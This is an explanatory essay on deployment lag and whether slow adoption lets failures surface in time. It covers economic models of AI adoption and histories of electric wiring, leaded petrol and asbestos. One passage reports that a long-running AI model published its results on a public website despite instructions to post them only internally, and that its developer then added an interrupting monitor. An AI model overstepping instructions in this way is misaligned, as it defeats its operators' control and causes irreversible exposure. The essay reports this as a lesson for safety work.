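# Deployment lag and the early discovery of AI failures

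## What is deployment lag, and when would it protect anyone?

Deployment lag is the delay between when a technology can do something and when it is in general use. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how long this delay will be for AI systems and whether it does any good. Some hope that slow adoption will work like a trial, with early adopters running into failures while everyone else can still manage without the technology. Others fear that rival companies and governments will rush it into use before anyone can learn from those failures. Both views depend on how fast a technology spreads compared with how fast people find and fix its problems.

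### From invention to general use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divided this process into four stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products that people and businesses can use. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, often with changes to laws, norms and the structure of firms. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matched each stage with a way of measuring it: benchmarks for methods, studies of how much a tool helps its users for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the adaptation that follows. A record benchmark score is therefore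 evidence about invention but little evidence of how many hospitals or banks rely on the result.

Deployment lag has two parts. The release lag is the time between a developer having a working system internally and offering it to the public. The diffusion lag is the time between first public use and widespread use.

People can have access to a system without using it, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They recall that in the 1990s computers were expensive, internet connections were slow and there were few websites, so people gained some experience at work or at a friend's house before they bought anything for their home. A new AI capability can now reach hundreds of millions of people almost as soon as it exists, but use can still lag far behind. Almost a year after "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, became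 available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users were using them on a given day. A diffusion lag can also end quickly. When OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically with GPT-5, use of thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything.

### The timing condition

Two more delays concern failures. The discovery lag is the time between first real use and the recognition of a failure by someone able to act on it. If a nurse notices that a tool keeps missing sick patients but cannot get the hospital or the manufacturer to listen, the discovery lag continues. The response lag begins when the discovery lag ends and lasts until the failure is effectively corrected, so a patch that does not work does not end it.

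Dependence is the state in which withdrawing a technology would cost more than most users or governments will bear. The window is the time between first real use and dependence. It protects people from a given failure only if

discovery lag + response lag < window.

The condition applies to each failure separately. The same product may have an obvious fault that users report within a week and a subtle one that takes a decade of records to detect, and the window may be long enough for the first but far too short for the second. A failure that the developer finds and fixes before release no longer counts, so a long release lag can help if somebody uses it for testing. Even when the condition is met, early adopters bear the harm until the evidence arrives. Meeting it means only that withdrawing the product is still practical at that point.

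*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a related "control lag", which arises when consequential changes to a deployed system come faster than anyone can assess them and put an adequate response in place. The paper adds that such a lag does not prove that safeguards fail, since existing restrictions may already cover a change and a developer can postpone deployment until a response is ready. Such changes also complicate the timing condition. An AI product may change during its window, as its developer swaps the underlying model or connects it to new tools, and what early adopters learned about one version may not hold for the next. When an update introduces a fault, the discovery lag for that fault starts from zero while dependence on the product as a whole keeps growing.

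### A worked example

The logistic curve is a common model of adoption. It is S-shaped: use grows slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, and slowly again once few non-users remain. If the clock starts when 1% of potential users have adopted a technology, the share using it after *t* years is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + 99e^(−*rt*)), with *r* = ln 99 / *T*,

where *T* is the number of years that use takes to grow from 1% to 50%. Suppose that someone corrects a failure five years after the 1% mark. If *T* is ten years, the correction meets about 9% adoption. If *T* is two years, it meets over 99%.

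| Years from the 1% mark to correction | Adoption if growth to 50% takes ten years | Adoption if growth to 50% takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 9% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 91% |
| 5 | 9% | over 99% |

Only the ratio of the correction time to *T* matters, so a society facing adoption five times as fast must find and fix failures five times as fast to stay in the same position. A one-year delay also allows more additional adoption on the fast curve. If correction slips from year five to year six on the slow curve, adoption by then rises from 9% to about 14%. On the fast curve, a slip from year one to year two raises it from 9% to 50%. If dependence set in at 25% adoption, people would have about seven and a half years after the 1% mark in the slow case and eighteen months in the fast one.

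These figures are illustrative, and real adoption need not follow a logistic curve. Adoption is also only an indirect measure of dependence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put adoption of generative AI at close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, but Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reported that only a quarter of users used it every day. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can easily stop, but a hospital that uses an AI tool for a task and has dismissed the staff who once did it by hand cannot, even if no other hospital in the country uses the tool. Dependence can therefore develop well before majority adoption in some places and well after it in others.

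### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, gave the classic reason for expecting the timing condition to fail. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the motor car (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the trouble with air pollution or lead in petrol. By the time these harms were plain, decades later, the changes were hard to make.

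Collingridge argued that a mature technology is hard to change because other technologies have grown up around it, and many of them would have to change too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds a political obstacle, which is that groups form around a technology and acquire an interest in keeping it. Neither obstacle requires most people to use the technology, since a few well-placed suppliers and customers may be enough.

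AI already offers some support for the part of the dilemma about prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that most observers had not expected AI companions, or the delusions that flattering chatbots seemed to encourage in some users. They also noted that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised.

Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he focused on correction. He called a decision highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake and remove its costs, both quickly and cheaply. This is close to having a short discovery lag and a short response lag. Other remedies that Genus and Stirling list aim to extend the window instead, such as keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment so that no single technology becomes indispensable. For instance, a system made of many small units leaves more room to change course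 than one that relies on a few very large ones.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that a developer who cannot predict the harm cannot know how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody had the foresight or the instruments to estimate the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. The inevitable mistakes may also turn out to be trivial, and when a problem is pressing, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, it can be reasonable to accept a less flexible path. Croy answers that knowledge comes by degrees. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the consequences of electric cars than anyone in 1908 could say about cars in general. Many technologies fall somewhere between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and Croy calls finding out where "an empirical endeavour". This seems the better reading of the dilemma, which identifies two quantities that tend to move against each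 other but leaves open which matters more in a particular case.

### The argument from slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed argument that the condition will usually hold for AI. They first claim that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, they compiled about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them based on those predictions, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical models, mainly regression. Safety was a major reason, because complex models are hard to test under all the conditions in which they will be used. Safety also slowed self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because each round of road trials could be only somewhat larger than the last.

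They also claim that a system would have to "demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts" before anyone let it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and it would never be given anything important to do. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their work, describes the ordinary commercial version of this process, in which a small group of early adopters slowly builds the track record that more cautious buyers want.

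Together, the two claims imply that the window is longest where failure would do most damage, and that many failures come to light earlier, in settings where they do little. The evidence for this is mixed. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because the developers had trained it on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use for early warning. The case supports their view that use reveals faults that testing misses. But this fault came to light in hospitals, where lives were at stake, and it had not been found earlier in a lower-stakes setting.

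Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework is advice as well as a forecast. *Lab vs. Life* reduces it to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that no fast route exists to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies. The choice is that people will stay cautious even when capable systems make it tempting not to. A delay that depends on people staying careful offers less security than one that follows from the nature of the technology.

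Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents accept their argument for the near term. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two issued a shared statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both sides expected industries to hand over tasks slowly, as they became convinced that AI was reliable enough, and both thought that diffusion would help people learn about its risks. They limited these expectations to the period before what they call strong AGI, meaning systems that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. If such systems arrived within a decade, both sides agreed, AI would no longer behave like a normal technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) similarly defended the normal-technology framework unless and until some discontinuity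 occurs, for example through AI systems that improve themselves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still held in November 2026 that human and organisational change, more than capability, would set the pace. They accepted that slowing things down can gain valuable time, but objected to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

### The claim from rivalry

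The contrary claim is that competition pushes firms and states to adopt AI before the evidence is in. A firm that waits for a track record loses business immediately, while the failure it hopes to avoid may never happen. If a bolder rival gains customers in the meantime, the cautious firm has to follow or shrink. *Lab vs. Life* lists the likely bold adopters: nimble startups, countries with little regulation, and companies that disregard rules as Uber disregarded taxi laws. Such rivalry would affect every term of the timing condition. Firms and states would come to depend on AI sooner. The release lag could shorten, leaving more failures for the public to discover, and the response lag could lengthen, because whoever first withdraws a faulty system loses ground to those who keep theirs running.

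Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this risk. They define an AI arms race as a scenario in which competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI with inadequate oversight and control, so that riskier actors outcompete safer ones, and they note that such races were common in industries from steamboats to meatpacking. They argue that the races happened because companies could pass the consequences of poor safety on to others, and that regulation ended them by making the companies bear those consequences. They point to self-driving cars, where Cruise deployed more aggressively than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. The opposite happened in social media, where harms were hard to trace to any one product and regulators were slow to act. Much therefore depends on whether the firm that caused a failure bears the consequences, and soon enough to matter.

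They also concede that AI could be adopted too quickly for regulators to intervene in time, though in April 2025 they had seen no example of rapid adoption in consequential tasks. They leave military AI out of their analysis because its capabilities are classified and its dynamics are unusual, so their reassurance does not cover a field in which governments have strong reasons to fear falling behind.

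## Do failures surface with time or only with use?

The timing condition treats the discovery lag as a fixed number of years, but the lag may depend on how many people use the technology. If researchers can find a harm by studying a system for long enough (learning over time), slow adoption means that few people rely on the system when researchers find the harm. If a harm comes to light only through use (learning by use), slow adoption also delays discovery. Two economic models of AI adoption differ mainly on this point, and they lead to nearly opposite advice.

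### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models an economy of many sectors that all start with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may also bring a "disaster", meaning it turns out to have harmful uses, such as AI-aided cyberattacks or disinformation that damages democracy. After a disaster, every sector that uses the new technology causes damage each year, in proportion to the technology's capability. A sector returns to the old technology if it can, but with probability *η* it cannot, which is a simple form of dependence. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to give up ChatGPT even after it becomes clear that it harms learning.

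Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let *μ* be the probability that one is. If it is coming, it arrives at a rate *λ*, so the average wait is 1/*λ* years. As long as nothing happens, Bayes' rule makes the belief fall:

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that a technology is safe, because a disaster could have happened by then if one were coming. Suppose the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and that such a disaster would take 20 years on average to happen. The probability then falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that this learning does not depend on the number of users, but they also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

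A planner who wants the most output, net of damage, weighs the immediate gain from switching against the risk of getting stuck. Suppose that a sector would now produce *N* with the new technology and *O* with the old, that these grow at rates *G* and *g*, and that the planner discounts the future at rate *ρ*. Damage after a disaster is *δ* times *N*, with *δ* at least 1, so that it cancels out the sector's output or exceeds it. The sector should then switch when

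*N* − *O* > *μλη* [ *O*/(*ρ* − *g*) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *G*) ]

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, *μλη* is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and the sector cannot switch back. The brackets contain the sector's permanent loss in that case, which is the old technology's output plus any damage beyond the new technology's own output.

Optimal adoption is gradual because the potential damage, *δ*, differs between sectors. At first only the least dangerous sectors pass the test, if any do. Sectors with higher potential damage pass it later, as the believed probability of a disaster, *μ*, falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. If every sector had switched on the first day, a disaster would have left many of them unable to switch back. Adoption also tends to accelerate. The damage that the planner can tolerate is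 roughly inversely proportional to *μ*, so a fall from 4% to 2% raises it by about as much as a fall from 20% to 4%.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4%, growth under the old technology at 2%, and the chance that a sector cannot switch back at 50%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the two technologies start out equally productive. They set the initial chance of disaster at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser harms as well. On these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

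| Years until | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| The first sectors should switch | 18 | 9 |
| Half of all sectors should switch | 35 | 48 |
| All sectors should switch | 43 | 59 |
| All sectors do switch, if firms decide | 31 | 40 |

The faster-growing technology should start to spread sooner but finish later. In the safest sectors, damage would only cancel out the new technology's output, so the timing depends mostly on how soon the technology pulls ahead. In more dangerous sectors, the damage grows along with the technology and never stops. At 2.6% growth, a permanent loss is worth about 71 times its first-year size, and at 3.8% it is worth 500 times. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little. As growth approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.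 The model doesn't apply to growth above that rate, because future output would have infinite value.

This result depends on damage growing with capability. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman show that if damage is a fixed amount, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Faster growth also calls for faster adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the new technology's output. They consider growing damage more realistic for AI because, for example, disinformation does more harm when a system writes better. The long timetable also depends on slow learning. If the average wait for a disaster were five years instead of twenty, full adoption in the 2.6% case should come after about 21 years instead of 43.

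Firms follow the same rule as the planner but count only the damage they would bear themselves. The last row of the table uses Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, in which a firm's private damage is the square root of the damage to society, so a harm of 4 counts as 2. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to adopt although they should be among the last. In the model, a separate tax for each sector would correct both problems, and temporarily keeping the most dangerous sectors from adopting would partly correct them.

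### Gans's reply

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans objected to the assumption that people can learn about AI's harms without adopting it. He thinks such "lab learning" suits products like drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in tests as in use, but works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A laboratory study might show that generative AI makes school assessment harder, but not whether new ways of learning would make up for this over several years. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless at first and change behaviour only after its release. If such harms appear only with use, a pause would not reveal them. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises the argument by saying that the case for a pause depends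 on learning during it.

Gans's model has two periods. Suppose each unit of adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. The regulator initially believes there is a 30% chance that AI is harmful, and values second-period results 10% less than first-period ones. Expected damage is 0.9, so first-period adoption has an expected net benefit of 0.1 per unit. Let *x* be the share that adopts in the first period. If AI is harmful, the regulator finds out before the second period with probability *x*, so the chance of discovering harm rises from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption.

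There are three possible outcomes in the second period:

- AI is harmless (probability 0.7). Everyone adopts, for a payoff of 1.
- AI is harmful but the regulator has not found out (probability 0.3(1 − *x*)). Everyone adopts, for a payoff of 1 − 3 = −2.
- AI is harmful and the regulator knows it (probability 0.3*x*). If adoption is reversible, everyone stops and the payoff is 0. If it is irreversible, the first adopters are stuck and the payoff is −2*x*.

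With reversible adoption, the total expected payoff is

0.1*x* + 0.9[0.7 − 0.6(1 − *x*)] = 0.09 + 0.64*x*

This rises all the way to *x* = 1, so full adoption is best. Only 0.1 of the slope comes from the immediate benefit. The other 0.54 is the value of finding out. With irreversible adoption, the stuck users add a further term:

0.09 + 0.64*x* − 0.54*x*²

The payoff is highest at *x* = 0.64/1.08, or about 59%. A formula in the January 2024 draft gives about 77% for the same numbers, but it does not match the draft's own payoffs. The general conclusion does not depend on that formula and remains in the version published in *Economic Policy* (Gans 2025).

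With the same payoffs, the best policy depends heavily on the type of learning. Suppose research alone would reveal an existing harm with some fixed probability during the first period, and adoption is irreversible. If this probability is above about 19%, nobody should adopt until the research is done. Below that, everyone should adopt at once, because the research is too unlikely to reveal the harm to be worth waiting for. The next table assumes a probability above this threshold and adds a slightly more pessimistic regulator, for whom AI looks like a bad bet without further information.

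| Best first-period adoption | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use, 30% belief in harm | 100% | 59% |
| Learning over time, 30% belief in harm | 100% | 0% |
| Learning by use, 35% belief in harm | 100% | 46% |
| Learning over time, 35% belief in harm | 0% | 0% |

The pessimist who learns by use accepts an expected loss in the first period to gain information. This is worthwhile as long as the pessimist puts the probability of harm at no more than 49% when adoption is reversible, or about 37% when it is irreversible.

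As with successive versions of a product, experience with one design may not carry over to another. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans considers two competing designs. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being harmful. If everyone uses the first and no harm appears, they learn that it is safe but learn nothing about the second. If use is split evenly and no harm appears, each design's chance of being harmful falls to one third.

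### How many uses reveal a failure

Gans assumes that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to adoption. For a failure that strikes at random, simple probability gives a different pattern. If a failure occurs in a proportion *p* of uses, and the uses are independent, the chance of not seeing it in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

for small *p*. It therefore takes about three thousand uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure at least once. Ten thousand uses are enough for failures as rare as about one in 3,300, and ten million for failures as rare as about one in 3.3 million.

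| Failure rate | Uses for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 uses | Chance in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 0.01% | 10% |

This assumes the best case for learning by use, in which someone recognises the failure the first time it happens. If people notice and report only one failure in a hundred, discovering it takes a hundred times as many uses. The rule also does not apply to failures that more use by the same few people cannot reveal.

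Detecting common failures takes far less adoption than Gans's model implies. Suppose that full adoption in the first period means ten million uses and that the harm appears once in every 100,000 uses. With the same payoffs and irreversible adoption, the best first-period adoption level falls from 59% to about 5%, because even that much use would almost certainly reveal the problem. If the harm appears only once in ten million uses, the best level is about 57%. The argument for rapid adoption therefore applies mainly to rare failures.

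After 3/*p* uses, the expected number of failures is three, however rare the failure is. Three failures may be acceptable if each is a wrong answer that a user can correct, but not if each is a fatal accident. Fast adoption can also lead to more failures while people work out what to do. At ten million uses a day, a one-in-a-million failure will probably appear within hours. If a correction then takes 30 days, about 300 more failures will happen before it is ready. At 10,000 uses a day, it takes 300 days to reach a 95% chance of seeing the failure, but a 30-day correction period adds only 0.3 failures on average.

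### Iterative deployment

OpenAI makes a practical case for iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable systems and learning from the use of each. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap. On that view, it made sense to treat each early system with more caution than its abilities seemed to require, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. The company now expects continuous progress, in which experience with one system helps to make the next one safe, and argues that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also hopes that gradual releases will give society time to adapt.

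Developers can learn from a model's use without releasing it to everyone at once. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's account of GPT-2, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*. He said that GPT-2's release was itself incremental, with OpenAI sharing what it had learned at each stage, and that the caution had been responsible. OpenAI also allows that, if a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might limit access to trusted users or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

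*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a recent example. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and they saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, the model published its results on a public website despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. It then restored limited access and reported no serious breach of the safeguards in the following weeks. This supports the claim that use reveals failures that tests miss, but the learning took place during the release lag and needed only a small group of users. OpenAI soon closed the public submission, but its effects were already irreversible because other people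 had seen the method and went on to use it in their own work.

Developers can also test a new model on past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most safety tests are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in use, because they cover too few situations, are unrepresentative, and are usually recognisable as tests. The OpenAI team instead took anonymised conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. In tests with GPT-5 models, this correctly predicted 92% of the time whether error rates would rise or fall, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) confirms that the company now uses the method before releases. The method can supply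 many of the uses that the 3/*p* rule requires without exposing anyone to the new model. But the conversations come from people using an older system, so they may not include the new things people will try with a more capable one.

The main objection to iterative deployment is a form of Collingridge's dilemma, since the users who reveal failures may also come to depend on the product. Gans recognises this problem in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a commentary in The Namibian, noting that social media is now so widespread that there is no simple regulatory answer to worries about children's mental health. The commentary recommends small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and ways of making adoption easier to reverse.

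The objection is more serious if adopters become more likely to get stuck as adoption spreads. With Gans's payoffs and an estimated 30% chance of harm, full adoption is still best if half of all adopters would be unable to switch back, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, because the information is worth more than the extra risk. But if the proportion who are stuck rises with adoption, so that 20% are stuck at 20% adoption and everyone is stuck at full adoption, the best level of adoption falls to about 63%. Neither original model includes this effect, since Acemoglu and Lensman keep the chance of getting stuck constant and Gans treats adoption as either wholly reversible or wholly irreversible.

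### Which assumptions decide the matter

The two models differ less than their conclusions suggest. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn about misuse, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans accepts that irreversible adoption calls for caution even when learning requires use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy between the two. A regulator first decides whether to release a system at once or test it in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether to release the system to the public or withdraw it.

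The most important question is whether a small trial can reveal the harm. If it can, little is lost by waiting for the results, and there is no need to expose everyone. A small trial is likely to reveal failures that are frequent and easy to recognise, and the experience with OpenAI's long-running model suggests that it can also reveal some that formal tests miss. If the harm appears only after millions of uses, or once a whole school system or labour market has changed, a small trial may falsely reassure people. Wider use is then the only way to find out, but whether it is worth the risk depends on how much damage each failure does and whether people can still stop using the system.

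Reversibility matters almost as much, and it is partly a choice. A hospital that keeps staff who can do a task without AI can learn from wide use and still withdraw the tool. The case for faster adoption is therefore strongest where failures are rare, individually mild and easy to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to wait is sounder where a single failure could be catastrophic or adoption is hard to reverse, provided somebody uses the time to investigate.

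## Did slow spread expose failures in earlier technologies?

Electric wiring, leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) all did harm that their makers denied or failed to foresee. Their histories allow a rough test of the timing condition. Much of the evidence on the last three comes from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of 14 case studies published in 2001, and from a second volume published in 2013. *Twelve late lessons*, a chapter that draws the first volume together, reports that the editors asked every author when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators then did or failed to do. The table below applies similar questions to all four technologies.

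| Technology | First use | First credible warning | Widespread use | Effective correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric wiring (US) | About 1880 | 1881 | By 1920 | 1897 |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1923 | 1922 | Mid-1930s | 1975–1984 |
| Asbestos (UK) | 1879 | 1898 | Peak in the mid-1970s | 1999 |
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | By the early 1970s | 1987 |

The dates are approximate, and the milestones differ by case. For electricity, widespread use means that electric motors had overtaken steam engines in factories, and the correction is a national safety code. For leaded petrol, the correction is a 73% fall in lead use by US refiners.

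The time from first warning to correction was 16 years for wiring, about 60 for leaded petrol, a century for asbestos and 13 for CFCs. A late discovery did not necessarily mean a slow response. People used CFCs for more than 40 years before anyone raised the alarm, but governments then acted faster than they had on lead or asbestos. Officials heard the warnings about lead and asbestos without accepting them, so it is debatable when the discovery lag ended and the response lag began, but the timing condition depends only on the sum of the two lags.

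### Electrical fires

In May 1881 Thomas Edison assured New York's fire insurers that his lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". New England had at least 23 electrical fires by the end of that year, according to O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*. In October the insurers adopted a short standard, preserved as the New York Board of Fire Underwriters' *Text of 1881 "Code"*. Wires had to have 50% more conductivity than the lights required, a double coating of approved insulation, and non-conducting fastenings. The insurers made these rules "subject to future additions" about a year before Edison's first power station in Manhattan began selling electricity.

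In March 1896, 23 people met in New York to work towards a single national code. According to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, they represented insurers, architects, fire engineers, telegraph companies, General Electric and Westinghouse, among others. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* followed in 1897. An 1899 supplement listed approved fittings, with instructions that electricians use no others. The Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which insured mills, revised their own lists every quarter, so they could drop a faulty product within months. They also advised customers to write the code into contracts for electrical work.

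Electric power spread slowly through industry. By 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* Devine (1983) reports that steam engines still supplied about 80%, and that electric motors reached 78% only in 1929, about 45 years after a factory first used one. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, draw on the economist Paul David to explain the delay. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they had redesigned whole factories around production lines, reorganised the work, and changed how they hired and trained people. This took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central station.

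The insurers therefore had a national code in place before most factories switched to electric motors. But a small number of early users had revealed the fire hazard within months, so slow adoption did not expose it. Caution about fire did not cause the slow adoption either. Factory motors are an imperfect measure of exposure, because lighting caused the early fires and spread sooner. The existence of a code does not prove that fires became rarer, although insurers had a strong interest in making it work.

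The US Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST, first published safety rules for people who worked on live electrical equipment in August 1914, 17 years after the national wiring code. An electrocution is at least as conspicuous as a fire, and its cause is usually as plain. A likely reason for the delay is that insurers paid for burnt buildings, while workers and their families bore much of the cost of accidents.

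### Early warnings that changed little

The first warning about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. Needleman and Gee tell the story in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the 2013 volume. General Motors (GM) wanted an additive to prevent engine knock, the premature ignition of fuel, and its chemist Thomas Midgley chose tetraethyl lead. In 1922 the chemistry professor William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy roads and endanger the public. When the Surgeon General asked whether GM had considered the danger, Midgley replied that it had no experimental data, but he was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

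In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within about a week, and 35 more developed severe neurological symptoms. At least six others had died at two other plants. New York State banned leaded gasoline. The federal Bureau of Mines then published animal studies that appeared to show no risk to the public, but GM had paid for them, and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, had the right to approve drafts. Several leading public health scientists objected that the researchers had tested too few animals for too short a time.

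Industry representatives and health experts met in Washington in May 1925. Midgley had already announced, in The World's *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (1925), that the defence of Ethyl gas would rest largely on field experience. At the meeting Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of public use should have been enough to reveal any poisonings.

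This was a poor form of learning by use, because nobody was systematically looking for illness among the public, and slow poisoning would not have produced a sudden cluster of deaths. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted at the same meeting that the harm would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public or the government noticed.

The country could still do without the fuel at this point, and it did when Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. But the committee spent only seven months on its study of 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. Even if all 252 had breathed the fumes and none had fallen ill, by the 3/*p* rule the study could have ruled out only harms that affected more than about one person in 84 during that time.

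In 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, provided that regulations governed the fuel's distribution and use. It warned that wider use or longer exposure might still lead to chronic disease, and it urged the government to continue the research. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next 40 years Ethyl and GM conducted and funded all the studies of the additive. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of US petrol contained it.

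Asbestos spread over a much longer period, but the extra time did little good. Mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported lung injuries among asbestos workers and described the sharp, glass-like particles that a medical inspector had seen under a microscope. Officials ignored her findings without disputing them, according to Gee and Greenberg's chapter *Asbestos* in the 2001 volume.

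A year later the London doctor Montague Murray saw a patient who said he was the last survivor of ten people from his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry in 1906 that factories now took more trouble to control dust, so the disease was less likely. Nobody checked the patient's story or examined other workers at his factory, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

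In 1930, two British inspectors, Merewether and Price, examined 363 asbestos workers in the first health study of the workforce. They found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job and in none of those with less than four. A trial that followed the first workers for three years would have made asbestos look safe. The 66% figure was probably too low, because the study left out people who had already stopped work through ill health.

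Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process and led to just two prosecutions by 1968. Asbestos imports into what is now the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s, more than 75 years after Deane's report.

### Harms that appeared after wide use

Some of the worst effects of asbestos took even longer to appear. Lung cancer typically developed 20 to 25 years after first exposure, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. In 1960 researchers in South Africa reported 47 cases of mesothelioma and found that all but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos. Some had played on mine dumps as children, and a few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease.

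Gee and Greenberg call one problem with such delays the "latency lacuna". By the time past exposure has caused disease, factories have usually reduced their dust levels, so a manufacturer can argue that the evidence no longer applies. Nobody can settle the matter for another 20 to 40 years.

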